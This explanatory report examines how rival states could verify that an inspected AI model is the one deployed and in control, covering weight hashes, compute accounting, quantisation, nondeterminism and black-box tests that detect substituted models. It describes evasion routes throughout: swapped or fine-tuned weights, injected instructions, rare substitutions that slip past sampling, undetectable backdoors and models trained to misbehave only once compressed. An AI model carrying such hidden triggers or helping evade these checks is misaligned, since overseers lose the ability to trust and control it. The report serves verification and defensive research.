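# Verifying that an inspected AI model is the one deployed and in control

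## What must be shown to know that an inspected AI model is in control?

In arms control, verification means checking whether each party to an agreement does what it promised. Governments developed the methods for missiles and uranium over decades. Most of the research on verification for artificial intelligence dates from 2023 or later.

Suppose two rival states agree that one may inspect the other's AI model, and the inspectors conclude that the model will behave as the agreement requires. They still need to know that this model is the one running, that nobody has altered it since the inspection, and that no other system or person makes the decisions that matter.

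An AI model consists mostly of weights. These numbers, together with the model's architecture (the layout of the calculation), determine how it responds. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from the American company Meta, has 400 billion weights, of which 17 billion are used to produce any one piece of text. Training is the long computation that sets the weights, and inference is running the trained model to get outputs. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on much less data. It produces new weights with the same size and layout as the old ones, and the owner can keep using the old name.

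Maverick is also a well-documented case of a tested model that differed from the released one. Meta's announcement of 5 April 2025, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), offered Maverick for download and cited a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from different models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second on the site's leaderboard, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that was different from the version for download. Researchers found this in the fine print, as The Verge reported in *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

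LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced by the independent researcher Simon Willison (2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and added the downloadable version to its tests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the customised model gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, and the downloadable one ranked 32nd on 12 April. Gaps between neighbouring models on the list are often tiny, so the fall in rank looks worse than the fall in quality. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that "we experiment with all types of custom variants", and no explicit rule forbade this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of LMArena's data, found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on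 the site shortly before the release, with no duty to publish any of them. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later conceded that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

LMArena now lists only models that the public can use, and keeps each one available on its site for at least two weeks after listing. This rule is sensible for companies that intend to follow it. But when a model's owner serves it over the internet, LMArena receives only the model's answers and never handles its weights. The mismatch was discovered because Meta had published one version and mentioned the other in its documentation, and a rival state has no reason to do either.

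### Five claims that have to hold together

Researchers call the party whose AI is under scrutiny the prover and the party doing the checking the verifier. The verifier's most basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing a single digit in the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. At the end of an inspection, the two sides can compute and record the hash of the model's weights. The hash serves as a commitment, meaning that it fixes the data without revealing it. If the prover later produces a file, the verifier can quickly check whether it is the inspected one by comparing its hash with the recorded one.

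That settles a question about a file the prover chooses to show. It leaves open which file the prover's chips are using, and what anyone does with the results. For the inspected model to be in control, five claims have to be true at the same time:

1. The file the inspectors examined is the file loaded on the prover's chips.
2. The loaded file produced the outputs attributed to it.
3. Nobody has changed it since the inspection.
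4. No other capable AI system is running outside the agreement.
5. The model's outputs determine what people and machines then do.

A hypothetical case shows how each of the five can fail while the others hold. Two states, North and South, share a strait. North lets an AI model assign its patrol ships, and South's inspectors have examined the model and concluded that it will not send ships to block South's ports.

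North could pass the inspection and then load a different file, a copy fine-tuned in advance to prepare a blockade. This copy really does write the patrol orders, it never changes, it is North's only AI system and every ship obeys it. South simply never examined it. Alternatively, North loads the right file and leaves it running while a staff officer types the orders and sends them out under the model's name. (A subtler version keeps the model in the loop and slips an extra instruction into its input, so the outputs come from the right weights and the wrong question.)

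Even if North is honest at the inspection in March, its engineers could fine-tune the patrol model in June on three months of patrol records, perhaps with no bad intent, and the new version could start sending ships towards South's harbours. North could also leave the patrol model unchanged and have its ships follow it, while a second model in another building, which North never declared, plans cyberattacks on South's port authority. Or North could have only one model, unchanged and sending its orders on time, but give its captains sealed instructions to disregard those orders when a certain admiral telephones.

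These situations could look alike from South's side of the strait for months. Evidence for one claim also does little to support the next. For example, a flawless check of the loaded weights would not show whether the admiral is giving orders by telephone.

### Proving that a program ran, and proving that no other did

The claims about the loaded file and its outputs require proof that a particular program ran. Proving that no other capable system is running is much harder, because it means proving a negative.

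Showing that a particular program did a piece of work can require checking only that work. The prover keeps a log of inputs, outputs and the hash of the weights. The verifier picks entries and has the computation run again, which is called replay. If the weights with that hash turn the recorded input into the recorded output, that is good evidence that the claimed program did the work. With enough detail in the log, the verifier could become quite sure. But even a perfect log doesn't rule out another machine running something else.

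To rule that out, the verifier needs to know North's total computing capacity. Say North declares 10,000 AI chips at a facility, and the declared work accounts for 9,000 of them. Any hidden work at that facility has to fit on the other 1,000. The verifier could try to keep those chips busy by requiring North to run puzzles on them that are hard to solve and easy to check, such as finding an input that gives a particular hash. This works only if the verifier knows how many chips there are and how fast North can solve the puzzles, since North could use a secret shortcut to finish early and have time left over. And if North keeps another 5,000 chips in a tunnel, the verifier's conclusion will be wrong even if every chip at the declared facility is accounted for.

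*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), one of the earliest detailed proposals, applies the same structure to training. Software built into each AI chip would save a hash of the weights in the chip's memory at random moments, because the prover could swap in fake weights just before a predictable one. For each hash, the prover would later have to supply the record of a training run that leads to exactly those weights, and the verifier would test whether the record is genuine. A forbidden run would leave hashes of weights that no permitted run produces. Shavit describes the method as proving that a forbidden run did not happen partly by proving which runs did.

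This argument covers only chips the verifier knows about. Shavit therefore adds a third component, tracking chips from the few factories that make them, so that nobody can build up an unlisted stock.

Physical measurements do not easily supply the missing total, even inside a known building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that, for one type of Nvidia chip, a record of electricity use would in the worst case not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machines' declared capacity.

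### An opponent who would rather not get caught

No verifier can replay every computation or open every chip, so most proposals rely on random samples. How much a verifier can learn from a sample depends on the opponent.

Cryptographers traditionally designed protocols for two kinds of adversary. A semi-honest adversary follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, while a malicious one may do anything. Protocols that guard against malicious adversaries give stronger protection but are less efficient. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell proposed an intermediate kind, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat only when it is unlikely to be caught. They thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy fairly well, since a party caught cheating there loses its reputation.

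Aumann and Lindell measure protection by a deterrence factor, ε (epsilon), between 0 and 1. A protocol has deterrence ε if it detects any attempt to cheat with at least that probability. In their basic construction, one party prepares two scrambled copies of a computation, the other opens one at random to check it, and both use the remaining copy. A single doctored copy gets through half the time, so ε is 1/2. With ten copies, ε is 9/10. They state explicitly that some cheating can still succeed.

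How high does ε have to be? Suppose that undetected cheating is worth G to a state, and that detection wipes out the gain and costs L on top. Cheating then pays on average as long as (1 − ε)G is greater than εL, so deterrence requires

ε > G / (G + L).

To make cheating a bad bet, the chance of detection must exceed 10% if the penalty is nine times the prize, and 90% if the prize is nine times the penalty.

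This is why sampling is useful. Shavit assumes a covert adversary throughout, and the verifier has to find only one incriminating chip among the many used in a large training run. Samples also stay small as the number of records grows. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing a prover who misreports one record in a thousand.

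However, the assumption holds less well for control of a model, for two reasons. First, forbidden training takes weeks and leaves traces on many chips, but a forbidden decision can be a single event. North might let the agreed model write a million routine patrol orders and replace one on the day of a crisis. A sample of 3,200 orders would include that one about 0.3% of the time. Second, inspectors detect cheating only after it happens. A state that expects one undetected move to settle the dispute for good has a very large G and little reason to worry about what inspectors will find next month. The covert adversary is therefore a poor model of a government that thinks it is about to win, though it is reasonable for one that expects many more years of treaties.

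### Which claims the existing framework covers

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed breakdown of the problem. It starts with each party confidentially declaring the large groups of AI chips it owns and what it uses them for. It then divides verification into four subgoals.

- 1.A: the declared uses are accurate, so that models and outputs really came about as the prover reported.
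- 1.B: the declared uses, taken as accurate, have the properties that the rules require.
- 2.A: the declared chips have no large undeclared uses.
- 2.B: there are no large undeclared groups of chips, whether inside known data centres or anywhere else.

If all four hold, no large-scale use of AI chips has broken the rules. A successful inspection of the model's behaviour belongs under 1.B. The five claims about control correspond to the others as follows.

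| Claim | Subgoal | Where a gap remains |
|---|---|---|
| The inspected file is the loaded file | 1.A | Small deployments |
| It produced the outputs | 1.A | Rare substitutions that sampling misses |
| Nobody has changed it | 1.A for declared retraining, 2.A and 2.B for undeclared | Brief fine-tuning on few chips |
| No other capable system is running | 2.A and 2.B | Systems too small to count as large-scale |
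| Its outputs determine what is done | None | The whole claim |

Several of the gaps arise because Baker and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to "large-scale" activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They have good reasons for this, because smaller thresholds would bring inspectors into ordinary computing, and small violations are hard to tell from statistical noise. The restriction is a minor drawback for verifying limits on building frontier models. It is a bigger drawback for verifying which model is in control, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, and fine-tuning can be a small job too. Baker and colleagues doubt that a frontier model has to run at scale to be dangerous. They suggest that security features on the chips, or devices that record the traffic between chips, might also allow checks on small deployments,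 though these methods still need substantial research before they would withstand a determined state.

The four subgoals are also useful for judging partial solutions. Cankaya and colleagues designed a device that hashes all the data entering and leaving a data centre, so that an auditor can later demand the records behind any hash. It is meant to address 1.A and 2.A, and they leave undeclared chips (2.B) out of scope. The device could work very well within that scope, but a prover planning to cheat will look for the easiest route. Baker and colleagues therefore argue that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching one at the weakest subgoal. If South would detect a swapped file 99% of the time and a hidden data centre 30% of the time, its overall chance of catching a violation is about 30%, though small violations spread over several subgoals can complicate this.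 An agreement that needs only a positive claim, such as that a particular model answered particular queries, can skip some of the subgoals, but knowing who is in control also requires the negative claims.

Knowing that the inspected model is in control also requires showing that its outputs determine what is done. The framework doesn't cover this, because it accounts for chips and an admiral can veto an output without using any. Of the methods that Baker and colleagues survey, the closest to verifying it are those that rely on people: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These methods need little new technology, but they work less well when few people know the secret and those people are loyal. Both could be true if North gave sealed instructions to a few captains.

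## When do two AI systems count as the same model?

Suppose South's inspectors have recorded the hash of the patrol model's weights, and North has promised to keep using "the same model". A month later, North's engineers compress the weights to fit the model on fewer chips, and the hash no longer matches. The engineers insist that nothing important has changed, while South suspects a swap. The agreement can settle this dispute only if it defines "the same", and it could use any of four standards.

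1. Identical bits: the weights match the inspected file digit for digit. North may copy the file to other machines, but may not compress it or adjust a single weight.
2. Identical up to numerical error: North uses the inspected weights, and its results differ from a reference calculation only by the rounding that different chips and software introduce. North may change its hardware.
3. Behaviour within an agreed distance: North may use any weights whose outputs are statistically close enough to those of the inspected model. This permits compression, light fine-tuning and even a different architecture.
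4. Identity of the whole system: everything that shapes the outputs has to match. Besides the weights, this includes the system prompt (standing instructions that the operator puts before every input), the tools the model can use, its stored memory, the sampling settings that control how randomly it picks words, and any rules that route requests between several models.

### A hash is both too strict and too weak

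Operators often save memory through quantisation, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3.1 70B. Its weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the 4-bit version fits on one 80-gigabyte chip, while the original needs at least two.

A small example shows why compression can do so little harm. Suppose four weights are 0.83, −0.37, 0.12 and −1.40, and the compressed format can store only multiples of 0.2. The weights become 0.8, −0.4, 0.2 and −1.4. If all four inputs are 1, the weighted sum goes from −0.82 to −0.80. Compression has changed three of the four weights, one of them by 0.08, and given the file a completely different hash, but the errors mostly cancel and the sum moves by only 0.02.

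The same thing happens in full-sized models. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* summarises more than 500,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 models, in which one 8-bit format caused no measurable loss of accuracy and another lost 1–3%. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the text of 8-bit models from that of the originals, and the classifiers did no better than chance. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that every neural network has a counterpart of similar size, one layer deeper, that gives exactly the same output for every input, though comparing hashes would not show that the two are related.

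Two systems can behave differently even if their model files have the same hash. When Cai and colleagues wrote in the system prompt that the model was Llama, made by Meta, three models from other companies generally gave that as their identity. An operator can also steer a model by altering its intermediate values while it runs, without changing the file.

A language model keeps a temporary store of intermediate results as it writes, and operators can also compress this store as a routine way to save memory. In *Accuracy is Not Enough*, Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that such compression can destroy a model's safety training while barely affecting its accuracy. South would still see a perfect match between the hashes.

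### Why identical weights give different answers

The second standard allows for numerical error because computers keep only a fixed number of digits. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1234 and rounds to 1230, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1238 and rounds to 1240. Both calculations follow the rounding rules, but the order of the additions changes the answer.

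A language model performs billions of additions for each token (a word or part of a word) it writes. AI chips split long sums into pieces, and the software chooses the split partly by batch size, the number of requests the chip handles together, which varies with how many people are using the server. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis by the American AI company Thinking Machines, identifies this variation as the main reason that AI services give inconsistent answers. The same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave the same bits every time, which is evidence against the common explanation that processor cores finish in an unpredictable order.

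Thinking Machines sent the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times to one model set to always pick the most probable next token. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Tiny errors can change a model's output because two candidate tokens are sometimes almost tied. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Once the two outputs differ by one token, each later token depends on different preceding text, so the rest can diverge widely.

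Yuan and colleagues ran the same weights in 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model working at 16-bit precision, the score on a mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points, or about three of the 30 problems. Answer length varied by around 9,000 tokens. When they did the arithmetic at 32-bit precision, the variation on this test vanished.

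Engineers can also remove the variation by fixing the order of the additions. With software that did this, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical, though in a separate speed test a batch of requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a similar result for another popular serving program, which gave up to 18 different answers per test in normal mode but only one in deterministic mode. As *DiFR* (2025) points out, this works only while the model, the software and the type of chip stay fixed. If North may use several kinds of chip, South has to tolerate some harmless variation.

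A quantised model fails the first standard when compared with the original file, but it may be easier to hold to the second. Computers add whole numbers without rounding, so the order of addition doesn't change the total. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) compared two programs doing the same 8-bit integer calculation and found that between one and four of 524,288 results still differed, because of rounding after the sums.

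An agreement that uses the second standard should therefore compare the numbers inside the calculation, because comparing finished texts would produce constant false alarms. Cai and colleagues put 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, and the outputs never matched exactly, even though they always took the most probable token. The agreement also has to specify the reference software and chips, and the largest acceptable discrepancy. Any margin wide enough to allow for an innocent change of hardware also lets North make a deliberate change that shifts the numbers by the same amount.

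### Measuring how differently two models behave

The third standard needs a measure of distance. For a given input x, model A assigns a probability P_A(y|x) to each possible output y, and model B assigns P_B(y|x). Their total variation distance on that input is half the sum of the differences:

D(x) = ½ Σ_y |P_A(y|x) − P_B(y|x)|.

D lies between 0 (identical) and 1 (no overlap). Suppose that, given a certain report from the strait, the inspected model orders ships to hold position with probability 0.90, to escort a freighter with probability 0.08 and to block a port with probability 0.02. A modified model has probabilities of 0.85, 0.08 and 0.07. Then D is ½(0.05 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.05. No outcome's probability can rise by more than D, so a tiny D is reassuring. Here, though, the probability of blocking a port has more than tripled.

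An agreement also has to say which inputs count. For a set of inputs X, it could limit the worst case or the average:

D_max = the largest D(x) for any x in X

D_avg = Σ π(x) D(x), where π(x) is how often input x occurs.

If two models behave identically on 999,999 equally common inputs and completely differently on one, D_avg is one in a million and D_max is 1. South cares about D_max because the one input on which the models differ could come up on the day of the crisis.

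The distance between two models can also grow with the length of an answer. A distance of 0.001 on each token can add up to 0.39 over 500 tokens, so the limit should apply to complete answers or to the orders that follow from them. Qamar and colleagues prove that if the same procedure turns both models' outputs into something simpler, the distance between them can shrink but never grow. A limit on the text would therefore also hold for the ship orders, as long as North converts text to orders in the same way for both models.

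Models with similar benchmark scores can still be far apart, so the scores are a poor substitute for distance. Qamar and colleagues compared five models with compressed versions of themselves on four sets of questions, measuring distance for the next token only. On questions about everyday physics, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.3% and two 4-bit versions of it scored 77.1% and 77.2%, but their distances from the original were 0.05 and 0.22. Compression lowered Teuken 7B's score by only 0.2 percentage points, although the compressed version's distance from the original was 0.56 and nearly 5% of its answers switched between right and wrong. On another test, two small models answered "True" to every question at every level of compression, so their scores did not change.

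A minimum number of bits would not work well either. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) found that newer 3-bit and 4-bit methods often match or beat an older 5-bit one.

### What testing cannot rule out

South can estimate how much two models differ on average by testing them on random inputs, just as random checks of records can expose frequent misreporting. But the models could still differ by any amount on an input South did not test, and North may know exactly which input it plans to use.

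For some networks, South could prove that two of them agree on all inputs in a set without trying each one. Two networks are ε-equivalent over a set of inputs if their outputs always differ by less than ε, and top-1 equivalent if they always rank the same option first. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, built a tool that can prove such properties for some networks, including small ones that sort particle collisions. They also showed that proving top-1 equivalence is coNP-complete, as *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) had shown for ε-equivalence. No method can therefore prove either property efficiently for every pair of networks unless P equals NP, which is an open question.

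Cryptography gives a more direct reason for pessimism. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor in a classifier so that no efficient tester without the secret key can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse). The theorem covers only models that sort inputs into categories, and it does not show that every alteration would escape someone who studies the weights. Still, it means that passing a long series of tests is not enough for South to safely accept a new file.

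Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit to this kind of secrecy. If an attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels on training examples, a defender with full access to the model can reconstruct the rule that triggers it. But the defender needs as many labelled examples of the trigger as the attacker used, which North would be unlikely to supply. North also controls its own weights, so it doesn't have to rely on labels alone. The result is therefore more useful to a company that trains on data from strangers than to a state that receives a model from its rival.

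### What an agreement could say

The four standards suggest three definitions for a treaty. The first two standards start from a hash of the weights, the third leads to a behavioural tolerance, and the fourth leads to a manifest that lists every component with its hash or exact setting. Either side could abuse any of these definitions. North might hide a real change, and South might use a harmless one as a pretext to accuse North or leave the agreement.

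| Definition | What North may change | How North could exploit it | How South could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Everything else | New prompts, steering or routing | Call harmless compression a breach |
| Behavioural tolerance | Anything, within the limit | Rare substitutions and hidden triggers | Pick test inputs that exaggerate small differences |
| Manifest of the whole system | Whatever the list omits | Outside services, memory and inputs | Call a security patch a breach |

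A behavioural tolerance can let a provider use a different model for some requests. Cai and colleagues consider a provider that sends a random share of requests to a substitute. If that share is s, the distance between the mixture and the genuine model is s times the distance between the two models, so it can never exceed s. The agreement might set the limit at 0.05, which is about the distance that the gentler 4-bit compression of Llama 3.1 8B produced on a single token. North could then send a random one in twenty of its orders, or 50,000 out of a million patrol orders, to any model it liked and stay within the limit on every input. A much tighter limit would rule out ordinary compression, which the tolerance was mainly meant to allow.

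Loose definitions suit some methods of checking. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) propose spot checks on a model's intermediate values, reasoning that two models with very different outputs must also differ internally. Their formal guarantee covers only substitutes that behave substantially differently from the original. This would suit a customer who fears getting a cheap model at the price of an expensive one, but the guarantee might not cover a patrol model with one altered behaviour.

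The manifest is the strictest of the three definitions, but it is hard to decide what counts as part of the system. The weights, software, system prompt, sampling settings and routing rules are fixed and fairly simple to specify. Memory changes with use, so the manifest has to record its starting state and specify what may be added and by whom. It also has to specify which daily inputs are allowed and who may supply them, since North could put an instruction in a weather report as easily as in the system prompt.

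Outside services are even harder to handle. Kaneko defines full access to include the weights, system prompts and configuration, and excludes systems that consult an outside service for the hidden decision. A treaty can't leave such systems out. If the patrol model may query a remote route planner, the manifest would list only the planner's address, so North could replace the program at that address without changing the manifest. The manifest would have to cover the planner too, or the treaty would have to forbid the connection.

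A list of approved variants would remove much of the reason to loosen the definition. During the inspection, the two sides could run an agreed program that converts the original weights into smaller versions, such as 8-bit and 4-bit, and record the hash of each. South could repeat the conversion to check that it produces the same files. When North later needed to save memory, it could switch to a listed version without a dispute over whether the new file was close enough to the original. The list could also pair each version with particular software and chips, so that exact reproduction remains possible.

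Repeating the conversion shows South where a file came from, but each version still needs its own inspection, because North could train a model to behave well at full precision and badly once compressed. These extra inspections are the main drawback of the approach, since three versions of the weights, two types of chip and four system prompts make 24 combinations. Even so, a manifest with a short list of variants, backed by behavioural tests as an extra check, is probably the best of these options for two rivals. It limits North to systems that South has had a chance to examine, and it lets South easily tell an honest change of format from a swap.

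## Can a model be identified from its answers or from marks in its weights?

Comparing hashes works only if South can access the file that North's chips have loaded. After the inspection, North may only let South send questions and read the answers, as an AI company's customers do. Those customers have a similar problem, because a company can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Researchers developed most methods of identifying a model from its answers to help such customers. Other methods rely on a distinctive mark in the model's weights.

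### Comparing answers with a reference

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) treat the problem as a two-sample test. The tester asks the service and a trusted copy of the model the same questions, then checks whether both sets of answers could plausibly come from the same probability distribution.

Suppose South asks the trusted copy and the service 100 times each for a number between 1 and 10. The trusted copy picks 7 60 times, and the service picks it 40 times. To test whether luck could explain the gap, South pools the 200 answers and randomly splits them into two groups of 100, repeating the split thousands of times. The groups' counts of 7s differ by 20 or more in fewer than 1% of the splits, so luck is a poor explanation.

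South has to decide in advance how rare a gap must be before it accuses North. This sets the false-alarm rate, the chance that an honest provider fails the test. Researchers usually choose 5%. If South tested North every week at that rate, it would make two or three false accusations a year, which is a lot for a treaty between rivals. A lower rate would mean fewer false accusations, but it would also reduce the test's power, the probability that it catches a real substitution.

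Simple questions like this one work surprisingly well. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask models to choose among letters, numbers or colours, since different models have different favourites. With five questions and 250 requests in total, they achieved high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models, and a test cost less than five US cents on each of the four models they priced. The method needs only stored reference answers, which South could collect during the inspection, so South would not have to keep a copy of North's model. However, a service can fail the test because of small changes to its settings, even when the model is the same. North could also easily recognise the questions and take special care over them.

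### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test whose queries look like ordinary traffic. To use it, South needs a copy of the model that it can run itself.

1. South takes 100 prompts from a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. It sends each prompt once to the service and 100 times to its own copy, and limits every answer to 30 tokens.
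2. South uses its copy to score all the answers. At each position in an answer, the copy ranks every possible next token from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens that actually appear, so a predictable answer gets a low score.
3. For each prompt, South calculates what fraction of the copy's 100 scores are below the service's score, and splits ties at random. If 62 scores are lower, 4 are tied and the random number is 0.5, the fraction is (62 + 0.5 × 4)/100 = 0.64.
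4. South checks whether the 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They should be if the models are the same, because the service's answer is then just one more draw from the copy's distribution. If the service uses a model whose word choices are unlikely under the copy, the fractions bunch up near 1.

The last step uses a standard measure of unevenness, the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With n fractions sorted from smallest to largest, r₁ to rₙ, it is

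ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]².

South rejects the service if an honest one would produce a value this large less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from a substitute model from none to all, and averaged the test's power (its chance of detecting the substitution) over that range. A test that flagged substitution at random 5% of the time would score 0.05. The rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 when the provider had added a hidden prompt telling the model to ignore its safety rules. It also detected fine-tuning on 500 examples within the first pass through the data.

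Compression was harder to detect. The test scored between 0.39 and 0.64 on 4-bit versions of three models. On 8-bit versions it scored 0.13 for Llama and 0.05 for both Gemma and Mistral, which is no better than guessing for the last two. A customer might not mind an 8-bit copy, but if the treaty defines the model by its hash, the copy is a breach that this test would not detect. Zhu and colleagues did not try the test on a provider who knows how it works.

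### Allowing for honest differences

The rank-based test assumes that the service and the reference copy use the same settings. Even trivial differences can distort the results of tests of this kind. When Zhu and colleagues applied Gao's method to one commercial service, it flagged the service every time. The method compares texts character by character, and the service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the method flagged the service 21% of the time.

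Honest providers also differ in more substantial ways. They choose their own temperature (a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words), exclude the least likely words, penalise repetition or add a system prompt, often without documenting these choices. *AgentProv* (2026) describes how a provider's system prompt can lead to false accusations based on text-based tests, and proposes instead comparing which software tools the model chooses.

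*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that an honest provider could be using any of many acceptable settings, so a test has to tolerate all of them. Older tests lose their power when the tester makes this allowance. With 200 requests, neither the rank-based test nor Gao's could detect a provider that used a substitute model for 10% of its answers.

A change of settings tends to shift all of a model's answers together, while occasionally substituting another model adds a few odd answers to a normal batch. API-TAIL therefore corrects for the overall shift and then counts the odd answers that remain.

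The tester runs each answer through a copy of the claimed model to measure how unlikely it is. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. At position t, let sₜ be the surprisal of the token that appeared, Hₜ the average surprisal that the claimed model would produce there, and σₜ² its variance. The score of the whole answer is

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

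Suppose the claimed model's total surprisal would average 28, with a standard deviation of 3. An answer with a total surprisal of 40 then has a z-score of 4, which is very unusual for that model.

To correct for the settings, the tester recalculates every score at 151 temperatures between 0.30 and 1.80, keeps the temperature at which the scores add up to roughly zero, and then counts the answers with z above 3. Mei and colleagues set the acceptable number of such answers by generating text from the claimed model under 16 to 19 honest settings. For each setting, they found the count that an honest service would exceed only 5% of the time. They used the highest of these counts as the threshold, which was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

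They tried the test on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, which many companies offer through the marketplace OpenRouter. On 26 honest endpoints (separate access points to a model), the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. They then simulated dishonest services by mixing in real answers from other models. The table shows how often the test, using 200 requests, detected that 10% of the answers came from another model. Short answers had at most 30 tokens, and long ones up to 400.

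| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a sibling | 89% | 100% |

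The test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. This is impressive for a test that costs less than 16 US cents in fees and takes a few minutes on one chip. The exceptions all involved the previous release of the same model. When that release came from its developer's platform and gave long answers, the test caught it at most 7% of the time, even when the release wrote a quarter of the answers. This is a bad sign for South, because a fine-tuned patrol model would probably resemble the inspected one more closely than another company's model does.

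The test also detects some breaches much more reliably than others. One service added its own system prompt, and the test flagged it in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. But the test almost never flagged three services that ran Qwen at 4 bits. Both changes would breach a manifest that didn't list them.

South would have an advantage over an ordinary customer because a treaty could specify the provider's settings, and not knowing them causes much of API-TAIL's difficulty. South could then allow for a narrower range of honest behaviour and set a lower threshold. With the present thresholds, a provider that substituted 1% of its answers would normally pass, because a sample of 200 would contain only about two substituted answers. A lower threshold would help detect substitution at that rate, but it would not help detect a single false order on the day of a crisis.

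### Benchmarks, log probabilities and later changes

Simpler checks are less reliable. Benchmark scores barely reveal whether a model has been compressed. Cai and colleagues found that an 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B scored 33.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 29.6% for the original. When asked to identify themselves, models usually gave the correct family name, but fewer than 5% of their answers about size or compression were right.

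Gao's test also failed against random mixing in their experiments. On the larger Llama model, the test had some success when every answer came from the compressed version. When only 20% did, it detected the compressed version about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

Cai and colleagues got the strongest evidence from log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. These can reveal compression or a minor version change, but they also vary slightly with the chips and software used. Of the 11 commercial services surveyed in March 2025, four supplied no log probabilities and the others gave them for at most 20 tokens at each step. A treaty could require North to supply them, but they would still come from North's own machines. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software method available to an outside user was reliable against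 a determined provider.

South might instead test whether the service has changed since the inspection. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does this with inputs on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. At the lowest temperature, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these inputs it varies between the two. A tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that one of the tokens stops appearing.

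To find such inputs, the tester sends random inputs to the service three times each and keeps those that get different answers. On most commercial services this took fewer than 1,500 requests. The tester then records how often each token appears and repeats the measurement later. Chauvin and colleagues applied the method to 131 endpoints, and it cost about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only text.

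Monitoring like this can catch faults that the owner has missed. Chauvin and colleagues recount that technical errors at the AI company Anthropic in 2025 degraded its Claude models' answers for weeks before anyone identified the problem. At the peak, the errors affected 16% of requests to one model. The method's main limitation for South is that it detects a change from a baseline but does not identify the model. South would have to record the baseline while its inspectors could confirm that the right file was loaded. An innocent change of chips or software might also cause a false alarm.

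### Marks planted in the weights

A fingerprint is any trait that identifies a model, and a watermark is a fingerprint that somebody planted on purpose. Researchers use the terms inconsistently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* that one common technique is called both "instructional fingerprinting" and "backdoor watermarking".

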